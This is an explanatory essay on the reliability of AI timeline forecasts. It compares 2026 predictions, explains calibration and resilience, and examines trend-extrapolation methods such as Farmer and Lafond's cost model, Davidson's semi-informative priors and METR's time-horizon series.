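# How confident can public forecasts about AI be?

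## What a forecast about AI says, and what it means to be confident in one

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or effect. Researchers, heads of AI companies, professional forecasters and bloggers publish timelines, and officials, funders and people choosing a career try to plan by them. Most timelines refer to one of two thresholds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, although forecasters differ on exactly what qualifies. Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. Some forecasters expect AI to cross one of these thresholds within two years, while others expect this near the middle of the century. People at both ends of the range often state their views firmly.

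### Forecasts current in 2026

Four rows of the table below come from a late November podcast episode, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), in which Patel questioned Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The philosopher Toby Ord published his forecast in March, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The expert panel's figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The two Metaculus figures are from its list of AGI questions as of 26 July 2026. Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts from the public and publishes a combined median.

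| Who | Exact event | Median or probability | Date stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AIs more competent than any human expert, before 2029 | Above 50% | November 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research, in 2027 | Slightly above 50% | November 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | AIs more competent than any human expert, before 2029 | About 20% | November 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | "Full automation" | Median 2040 | November 2026 |
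| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 | March 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Most panel members agree that AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | June 2026 |
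| Metaculus | "First general AI system": one system that passes a set of tests | Median October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI": an easier set of tests | Median August 2028 | July 2026 |

Only Kokotajlo's and Erdil's figures for 2029 are probabilities of the same event. The two men differ mainly over how strongly AI research done by AI would speed up further AI research, and by Patel's account both think the gap between their probabilities is not huge. The other forecasts in the table are each about a different event, so a gap between two dates cannot be read as a disagreement.

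The differences are large. Ord's event is a change in the world, while the Metaculus event is a set of test results. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and reproduces the start of its criteria: a single unified software system must pass a two-hour Turing test, exchanging text, images and audio with judges who are trying to identify it as the machine. A system might pass that test without much changing the pace of science. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses an even stricter standard. The AI must be on sale and must beat the professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and more than half of the panel must agree that all this has happened. Patel's introduction gives Erdil's 2040 median for "full automation" but doesn't define the phrase.

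The date in a forecast can depend heavily on how the event is defined. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked and revised, cite a survey that asked AI researchers two versions of the question. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Even with the definition fixed, changing how the question was framed moved answers by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues do not think definitions explain all the disagreement, since people in the same organisation who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

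Careful forecasters name the event they are predicting. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen things people may mean by "timelines", including the first system with some particular capability, the first large physical effect, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Scott Alexander, who defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, forecasts the delay between ability and use separately. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them.

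Any definition of AGI leaves some vagueness. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from below and sensibly plan for it, but once they are in the thickening mist they cannot agree on when they entered it. Similarly, a forecaster may have trouble naming the year AGI arrived, even after it has arrived.

### Reading a distribution

A point estimate is a forecast given as one number or one year. A distribution spreads probability over all the possible dates, and anyone who reduces it to a single year has to choose which feature to report. Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord reported it in March 2026, shows how much the year depends on that choice. It is a forecast of when an AI system will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks".

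The mode, or single most likely date, was 2028 in this distribution, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such a system would exist by then. His median, the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened, was 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050, with a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and a 10% chance of a later one.

The mode comes before the median because the distribution is lopsided. AI cannot arrive in the past, so the early side is short, while the late side spreads a little probability over each year for decades. The mean is usually later still, because even a small chance of a very distant date raises it. For a question that appears on both sites, Manifold's market reports a mean of 2036 and Metaculus reports a median of 2032. Different people forecast on the two sites, so the shape of the distribution may explain only part of that gap.

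A newspaper could therefore correctly give either 2028 or 2030 as Kokotajlo's forecast, but either year would probably mislead readers. Ord points out in his Forethought piece that almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean something like three to five, whereas Kokotajlo's range ran from about one year to more than twenty-five. Ord also divided the distribution by American presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. On these numbers, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

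Forecasters can show the spread of a forecast with a few numbers. Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In August 2025, the crowd forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 25% chance by November 2027, 50% by July 2032 and 75% by December 2041, with 1.4% of the probability beyond 2199.

A median can also depend on a condition that is easily lost when people quote it. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, and they gave that assumption an 80% chance. Together, these answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, which is half of 80%. The panel's conditional forecast reaches 75% by 2065, which implies an overall chance of about 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the institute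 reports the median answer to each part separately, but they show that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what the panel answered.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them should happen. She was overconfident if only fifty happen and underconfident if ninety do. Intervals can be checked the same way: over many questions, the truth should fall inside her 80% intervals about four times in five. If it always does, her intervals are too wide.

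A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but cannot predict how the next toss will land. A useful forecaster also has to give high probabilities to things that happen and low probabilities to things that do not.

Forecasts about AGI mostly can't be checked this way. Under any one definition the event happens once, and a forecast of 2040 can't be scored for a long time. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters can score themselves sooner on nearer-term questions about AI, many of which use a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds at about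 half of the test tasks that take a skilled person four hours, and does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

METR also publishes a stricter time horizon, set at 80% success. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The record was then an hour and a half, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The panel had apparently expected slower progress than was already occurring, though one question isn't enough to measure calibration.

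It is also unclear what a good score on such questions would prove. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons describe performance on benchmark tasks, which testers choose partly because a machine can mark them. He also argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in ordinary work. If he is right, a forecaster could predict METR's chart well for years and still be badly wrong about when AI will automate a profession.

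### Two senses of confidence

People call a forecaster confident for two different reasons, which they often confuse. The first is that the forecast gives a probability close to 0 or 100%, or a range of likely dates only a few years wide. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was confident in this way in early 2025 when he wrote that AI equal to a country of geniuses would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". The second is that the forecast is resilient, meaning that new evidence would change the stated probability very little.

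We can make the difference exact with a coin. Two people each say that the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%, and neither is sure that the coin is fair. The first has never seen the coin and treats every possible bias as equally likely. The second has watched about a thousand tosses, half of them heads. Statisticians write such beliefs as Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the weight given to heads and *b* is the weight given to tails. The probability of heads on the next toss is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each head adds one to *a*, and each tail adds one to *b*.

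The first person starts from Beta(1, 1) and the second from Beta(500, 500), so both give heads a probability of one half. The coin then lands heads three times in a row. The first person moves to Beta(4, 1), which raises her probability of heads to 4/5, or 80%. The second moves to Beta(503, 500), which raises his to 503/1003, or about 50.1%. He would need 1,500 heads in a row from the start to reach 80%. Before the first toss, both would have accepted the same bet at the same odds, and an interviewer who asked only for a number could not have told them apart.

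The first person's 50% is reasonable even though she knows it will change as soon as the coin lands. It will rise to two thirds after a head or fall to one third after a tail, and since she thinks these equally likely, her expected probability after the toss is still one half. In general, a consistent forecaster can expect to revise a probability by a lot, but not in a known direction, because anyone who foresaw the direction should already have revised it.

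The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published frequent revisions to its forecasts in 2026. One of the milestones it forecasts is the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed but that they felt "somewhat more confident" because their modelling and evidence had improved.

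Less than three months later they made a much larger change. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, meaning roughly AI that a company would prefer on its own to the best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought it likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's spring forecast, which gave 27% by 2028, was out of date.

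The biggest cause of the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. The most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This surprise alone is weak evidence about calibration, since events with a 4% chance should happen one time in twenty-five, and METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. But it does show that the August forecast was not very resilient, because one report was enough to move it by a year or more, even though the added confidence that month had rested on a better model.

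Zvi was more critical. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months, and that people who changed their minds only when METR confirmed it were making revisions they should have made earlier. He was in effect accusing them of breaking the coin rule, because by his account they could have foreseen which way their forecasts would move. He put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

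A wide range of dates does not mean that a forecaster is ready to revise, and a narrow one does not mean that they are stubborn. A physicist who knows the half-life of a radioactive atom has a very wide distribution for the moment of its decay, and nothing she reads tomorrow will change it. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI, from 3 years to 100, is wide because he thinks lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution, and the width alone does not show how far a striking result would shift it. New evidence can also widen a forecast. When a reader asked whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty about the automated coder, a member of the AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, but that signs of slower progress could increase it by spreading the probability over more of the distant years.

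A steady forecast is also weak evidence of resilience. The Metaculus median for the first general AI system was July 2032 in August 2025, September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, and October 2032 in July 2026. That is little movement for a busy year in AI, but good and bad news may have cancelled out, or some forecasters may have moved their dates earlier while others moved theirs later. Over an earlier five-year period, the average forecast on the site had gone from about fifty years away to about five.

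A view can thus be firm because it gives little probability to the alternatives, or because its holder does not expect to revise it, and a forecaster needs different grounds for each. The first question is whether the evidence about AI permits either kind of firmness. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert and judged none of them especially reliable, which is discouraging but leaves open how much a careful person can still conclude. The second question is how people signal that a view is tentative. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to interpret what probability the company had in mind, because words such as "we expect" suggest more than 50% and the wording varied between statements. The third question is what happens to a view when it is publicised. When the AI Futures Project released a new model,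 the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared its median-based date with the group's old mode, as the group complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. If a distribution is skewed towards later dates, that comparison shows a delay even when the forecaster has not changed his mind.

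## What a short history can support

Whether a short record can support a forecast depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches and how erratic progress is from year to year. AI research became a named field in 1956, and METR's series of time horizons, the source of the doubling times people now quote, starts with models from 2019. Sceptics often object that a record this short cannot support any forecast. Researchers have measured how much a short record matters when forecasting the costs of many technologies.

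### Extending a trend in cost

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) asked how wrong forecasts would have been if they had simply extended the past trend in a technology's cost. They started from a general form of Moore's law, in which cost changes by a roughly constant percentage each year and the rate differs between technologies. For example, solar modules had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, while coal, after adjusting for inflation, cost about the same as in 1890.

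A constant percentage change becomes a straight line when we take logarithms, so the model uses the logarithm of the cost. If *y*ₜ is this logarithm in year *t*, then

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

where *μ* is the drift, or average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is the year's noise, a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended. If a shortage makes solar modules dearer this year, the forecast for every later year rises too. Someone who fits an ordinary straight line assumes instead that the price will return to the line.

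The forecaster does not know *μ*. She estimates it by averaging the last *m* yearly changes, and to forecast *τ* years ahead she adds this average to the latest value *τ* times. Her forecast can miss for two reasons:

- The coming years bring noise that she cannot foresee. Each year's noise has variance *K*², so over *τ* years the total has variance *τK*².
- Her estimate of the drift is off. An average of *m* noisy changes has variance *K*²/*m*. She repeats the same mistake in each of the *τ* years, which multiplies the error by *τ* and its variance by *τ*², giving *τ*²*K*²/*m*.

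One error comes from future noise and the other from past noise, so they are independent and their variances add:

expected squared error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The number *m* counts yearly changes, so *m* = 5 requires six years of data.

The forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same few changes. She will sometimes get a value that is much too small, and her errors will then be enormous by comparison. If we measure the error in units of her estimated *K*, its expected square is

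(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The extra factor is the variance of a Student t distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, which the error follows once *K* is estimated. The factor is 2 for five yearly changes, about 1.1 for twenty, and infinite for three.

| Years ahead (*τ*) | Yearly changes observed (*m*) | *τ* + *τ*²/*m* | With the small-sample factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
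| 5 | 20 | 6.25 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 30 | 60 |
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 16.8 |

Solar modules show how large these errors can be. Their drift was about −0.10 a year and their noise about 0.15. Suppose a forecaster knew the noise but had estimated the drift from only five yearly changes. Her central forecast for ten years ahead would be 37% of today's price, with a standard error of √30 × 0.15, about 0.82 on the logarithmic scale. She could say with nearly 90% confidence that modules would be cheaper, but the range within one standard error of her forecast would run from 16% to 84% of today's price. Even a very short record can therefore support a fairly firm view about the direction of change while leaving its size very uncertain. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes for solar modules, and in 2015 they gave only about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level.

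The two parts of the error are equal when *τ* = *m*. When a forecaster looks further ahead than her record goes back, uncertainty about the trend contributes more to the error than future noise does. A longer record would reduce the uncertainty about the trend, but the noise term, *K*²*τ*, would remain even if the record were endless.

Under this model, testing twenty AI models a year instead of two would improve the estimate of the noise, but only more years of data would improve the estimate of the drift. The drift is estimated by the average of the yearly changes, which equals the last value minus the first, divided by *m*, because the values in between cancel. METR's series covers about seven years. If time horizons behaved like the costs in this model, two thirds of the expected squared error in a forecast for 2040 would come from error in the estimated drift.

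### How the formula did on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. They went back to past years, forecast later costs using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They had data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer. For most of the work they set *m* at 5, a value they kept small so that even short series would yield many forecasts. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years ahead.

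The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to correlation between years, since a year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another. They chose the strength of the correlation to make the predicted errors match the observed ones, and the two then agreed at almost every horizon. The correlation estimated directly from the individual technologies was much weaker on average, and using it still left the predicted errors too small. There were also signs that progress was slower than predicted in forecasts more than eleven years ahead, though few of the series were long enough to test this.

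The data contained several structural breaks, where the trend in a technology's cost changed permanently. Farmer and Lafond neither removed nor modelled the breaks, so their measured forecast errors include the errors that the breaks caused. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make costs unpredictable. Forecasts also improved with longer records, up to sixteen yearly changes, the most they tested in their main comparison. If trends had been changing constantly, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

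A forecaster with six years of data on the cost of hard disks or plastics could make a useful forecast and estimate roughly how wrong it might be, even though those trends could break and sometimes did. This makes it hard to dismiss every AI forecast on the ground that trends can break. A sceptic can reply that AI is more prone to breaks than those technologies were, but would need evidence about AI to support that claim.

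An optimist cannot assume that the result applies to AI either. Farmer and Lafond studied unit costs, partly because costs are comparable across technologies. Even then, they had trouble with units, because a television set from one decade is not the same product as a set from another. AI capabilities have no agreed unit. Nobody knows which test score would amount to AGI either, whereas a buyer waiting for solar power to become cheaper than coal knows what price to wait for.

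Farmer and Lafond used the full record to decide which technologies had improved, and dropped thirteen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and American corn. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would be dropped. The measured errors therefore describe technologies that improved over the whole record, and anyone who applies those errors to AI is assuming that AI will turn out to be one of these technologies.

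Technologies that improved faster also had noisier rates of improvement. The logarithm of the cost of milk in the United States fell by 0.02 a year, with noise of 0.02, while that of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 a year, with noise of 0.83. If AI fits the pattern, its rapid progress is a reason to expect large forecast errors as well as large changes.

### Events that have not happened yet

The cost model needs yearly measurements of some quantity. If we treat AGI as a single event, the record is only a string of years in which it did not happen. The mathematician Laplace proposed a rule for such cases and illustrated it by asking whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

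The rule of succession treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts from Beta(1, 1), like the person who had never seen the coin. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2), so the chance of another failure is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the year after that, it is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3). When we multiply *k* of these fractions together, everything cancels except (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next *k* years is therefore

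*k*/(*n* + *k* + 1)

From 1956 to 2026 there were 70 years without AGI, so the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12%. But we could start counting in 2012 instead, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest and researchers began turning to deep learning in large numbers. That leaves 14 years without AGI, and the chance becomes 10/25, or 40%.

Neither calculation contains a mistake. Starting in 1956 means treating the hand-written logic programs of the early decades and today's neural networks as attempts of the same kind, while starting in 2012 means treating the earlier failures as irrelevant to the methods now in use. Both positions are defensible, and there is no way to choose between them using the rule itself.

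This is an example of the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases we compare with a new one to get a base rate, and any new case belongs to many such sets. We could compare the coming decade with all the decades since AI research began, or only with the much shorter period since deep learning took off. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Hájek argued that the problem arises when probability is defined as a frequency, and that other accounts have their own versions of it, including the account that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. So a forecaster who calls 12% her personal opinion still needs a reason to believe 12% rather than 40%.

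More data can help when there are many cases to predict. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish finding one individual probability from predicting many individual cases at once. Statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem when there are many cases, but Roth and Tolbert hold that these tools alone cannot settle an individual case. Farmer and Lafond could check a method against thousands of forecasts about dozens of technologies, whereas the arrival of AGI is a single case whose outcome is not yet known.

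### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is the fullest attempt to choose reference classes for AGI openly. Davidson defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe about AGI timelines if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only two things each year: how much effort was going into AI research, and that AGI had not yet arrived.

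Davidson began with Laplace's rule and found that it gave absurd answers for the early years. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. The second figure also depends on trial length, which is arbitrary, and he calculated that it rises to 99% with monthly instead of yearly trials.

But the rule ignores everything except the count of failures. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the work, gives the example of a new building. If the building has stood for thirty days, Laplace's rule with daily trials gives a 49% chance that it will collapse within the next thirty. That is far too high, because we know that buildings usually stand for years. Similarly, we know that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

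Davidson put this knowledge into a "first-trial probability", the chance of success that seemed reasonable before any research had begun. If we write it as 1/*f*, the chance of success after *n* failures becomes 1/(*n* + *f*), and the chance within the next *k* years becomes

*k*/(*n* + *k* + *f* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *f* is 2. With *f* at 300, Davidson's preferred value, the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 is 2.6% if we count from 1956 and 3.1% if we count from 2012. The starting date hardly matters at this value, because someone who expected a long effort learns little from a few dozen years of failure. Under Laplace's rule, the same change in starting date raised the chance from 12% to 40%.

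The answer now depends mainly on *f*, and Davidson chose *f* by comparing AGI with four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggested | Weight Davidson gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | Some |
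| Other major technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1/100 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the class he weighted most, Davidson listed eleven scientific and technical achievements, which had taken a median of 75 years. His cautious estimate, which corresponds to a 25% chance of success within a century, was meant to correct for the failed projects that such a list leaves out. The class of transformative technologies has only two clear members, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. He got an upper limit from them by assuming that such events are more likely in years of faster technological progress. The limit from other technologies of 2020 keeps the method from predicting many more breakthroughs per decade than science has delivered. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, since AI Impacts had measured how long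 they take to resolve, but they resemble AGI the least.

Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. With failures counted up to the end of 2020, this range implied a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and his best guess was 4%.

Davidson then allowed for the growth of the field. A calendar year is a poor measure of effort if each year brings many more researchers than the last, so he also defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total work done. Research fields typically grow by about 4% a year, but he estimated that AI was growing by 11%, so each year contained more trials. His central estimate for 2036 rose to 8% under this definition, and to 15% when he counted growth in computing power instead.

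Davidson's final figures combine these approaches, with a 10% initial weight on the possibility that AGI cannot be built. He put the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

The framework is most useful for judging how much the long wait for AGI should lower the estimated chance that it arrives soon. Someone who starts with a 1/300 chance of AGI in the first year and then sees 64 years of failure lowers the chance for the next year only to 1/364. Davidson found that the failures up to 2020 tend to rule out estimates above 15% for AGI by 2036, but cannot justify estimates below about 5%. A forecaster who goes lower must be relying on something else, such as a belief that AGI would always have taken many centuries, or a judgement about the limits of current systems.

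### Objections to the method

Some critics reject the idea of a trial. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the framework, objected that a "first trial" at AGI is not clear-cut and has no sensible probability, and called the resulting prior "useless". Research is indeed not a series of independent yearly draws. If AGI needs several breakthroughs in order, the chance of reaching it in the first year is almost nothing and rises later. In the models of this kind that Davidson tried, the yearly chances came within a factor of two of his own after a few decades, because a forecaster who does not know how many steps remain must allow for the possibility that only one does. He tried only a few such models, so this answers part of the objection.

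The objection that the inputs are subjective is harder to answer. Davidson thought a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more, and he weighted his approaches by intuition. The economist Robin Hanson (2020), in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, observed that in less than ideal mathematical papers readers must dig for key assumptions scattered through the text. The most important assumption in this framework is *f*, and a reader who disagrees with Davidson about it can put another value into the formula. This makes the disagreement easier to locate but doesn't settle it. The 8% is not resilient, since someone equally careful might have published 3% or 15%.

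His judgements are also too coarse to reflect small changes in the definition of AGI. A slightly easier or harder definition would fit the same four classes and get about the same probability. This limits how well his figures can be compared with the forecasts current in 2026.

The framework also leaves out, by design, how capable AI systems are and how quickly they are improving. Davidson offered his result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust with such evidence. In 2021 he expected the omission to make his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Systems have improved a great deal since then, so the omission could now make the figures too low.

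## Extending a trend line: which data, which curve, which threshold

Davidson left out the evidence on how fast AI systems are improving. Forecasters who want to use it often extend a trend line, and the best-known one runs through METR's 50% time horizons. To get a date from that line, a forecaster must choose which models to include, what shape of curve to fit, and how high the curve must rise before the event she cares about happens. The data only partly determine these choices, and any of them can move the date by a year or more.

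### From tasks to time horizons

METR tests AI models on automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures each task's difficulty by the time a human needs to complete it. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to try them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate.

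Each model then attempts each task several times. METR assumes that the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, according to a formula that METR (2026) set out in a technical post in March. It can be written as

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, and *h* and *β* are numbers that METR fits separately for each model. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *β* controls how steeply success falls with length. The 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a *β* of about 0.6, which makes its 80% horizon about a tenth of its 50% horizon, or a little over one hour against twelve.

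A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success on two-hour tasks on average, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which assumes exponential growth. The line's slope gives the doubling time. In METR's first version of the series, published in March 2025, the doubling time since 2019 was about seven months.

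### The choice of window

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised series, Time Horizon 1.1, and reported separate doubling times for models since 2019, since 2023 and since 2024. We can compare them by using each to project when a model will reach a horizon of 167 hours, about one working month. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The target is 31 times longer, which is 4.97 doublings.

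| Models used for the line | Doubling time | Time needed for 4.97 doublings | Working month reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 976 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 650 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 days | February 2027 |

The earliest and latest dates are about a year and a half apart, even though every row starts from the same model and assumes exponential growth. The gap grows in proportion to the number of doublings. With a threshold of one working year (2,000 hours), the same doubling times give dates from December 2027 to July 2030.

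METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Both of the other estimates fall outside that interval. METR calculates such intervals by randomly resampling its tasks and the models' attempts, so they cover chance variation in testing but not the possibility that the forecaster chose the wrong window.

Forecasters have reasons for choosing each window. Those who start in 2024 believe that growth sped up around then and will stay faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, suggests that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. If the old doubling time had returned in July 2026, models would reach the working-month threshold in November 2027.

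The trend in the recent window is also the most easily changed by new releases, because the window contains few models and, as the error formula for costs showed, a short record gives a poor estimate of a trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, and judged that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before. After a few more releases, the doubling time on METR's old set of tasks was 109 days for the whole period since the start of 2024.

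### The choice of tasks

The figure fell again, from 109 days to 89, when METR changed the tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, up from 170, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the others.

The new tasks lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. If they had doubled every model's horizon, the whole line would have moved up with the same slope. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers the new set better overall.

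In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human times. Here too, the errors could move the line substantially but tilted it little. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The blogger could not test whether METR hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which might tilt the line. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizons of recent models would be underestimated more than those of older ones.

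The doubling time seems fairly robust to errors in measuring how long tasks take people, but much less so to the choice of which period of data to fit. Horizons themselves are uncertain by a factor of about two, but even a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings. It would move the date when horizons reach a working month by three and a half months at the fastest rate and by eight months at the slowest.

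### Measuring the newest models

The most recent models have the largest effect on where a trend appears to be heading, and METR has the most trouble measuring them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the horizons of the best models rose from about one hour to about four in 2025, a range in which METR's original set had only 14 tasks. By 2026 the problem was at the upper end, because no task in the new set was longer than 30 hours.

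On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method. Its program had penalised large values of *β*, which made every fitted curve too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, so removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, so it would delay the date when the trend reaches a working month by one to two months.

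Other reasonable changes had larger effects. METR's post in March tried several on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the estimated lengths of tasks | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
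| Adjust for errors and use only private tasks | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Oddly, giving the model extra successes shortens its horizon. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there force the fit towards a shallow curve, which raises the 50% horizon. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and lowers the horizon. The drop on private tasks comes mostly from a handful of public machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. METR's confidence intervals, often a factor of two in each direction, generally cover the effects of such choices.

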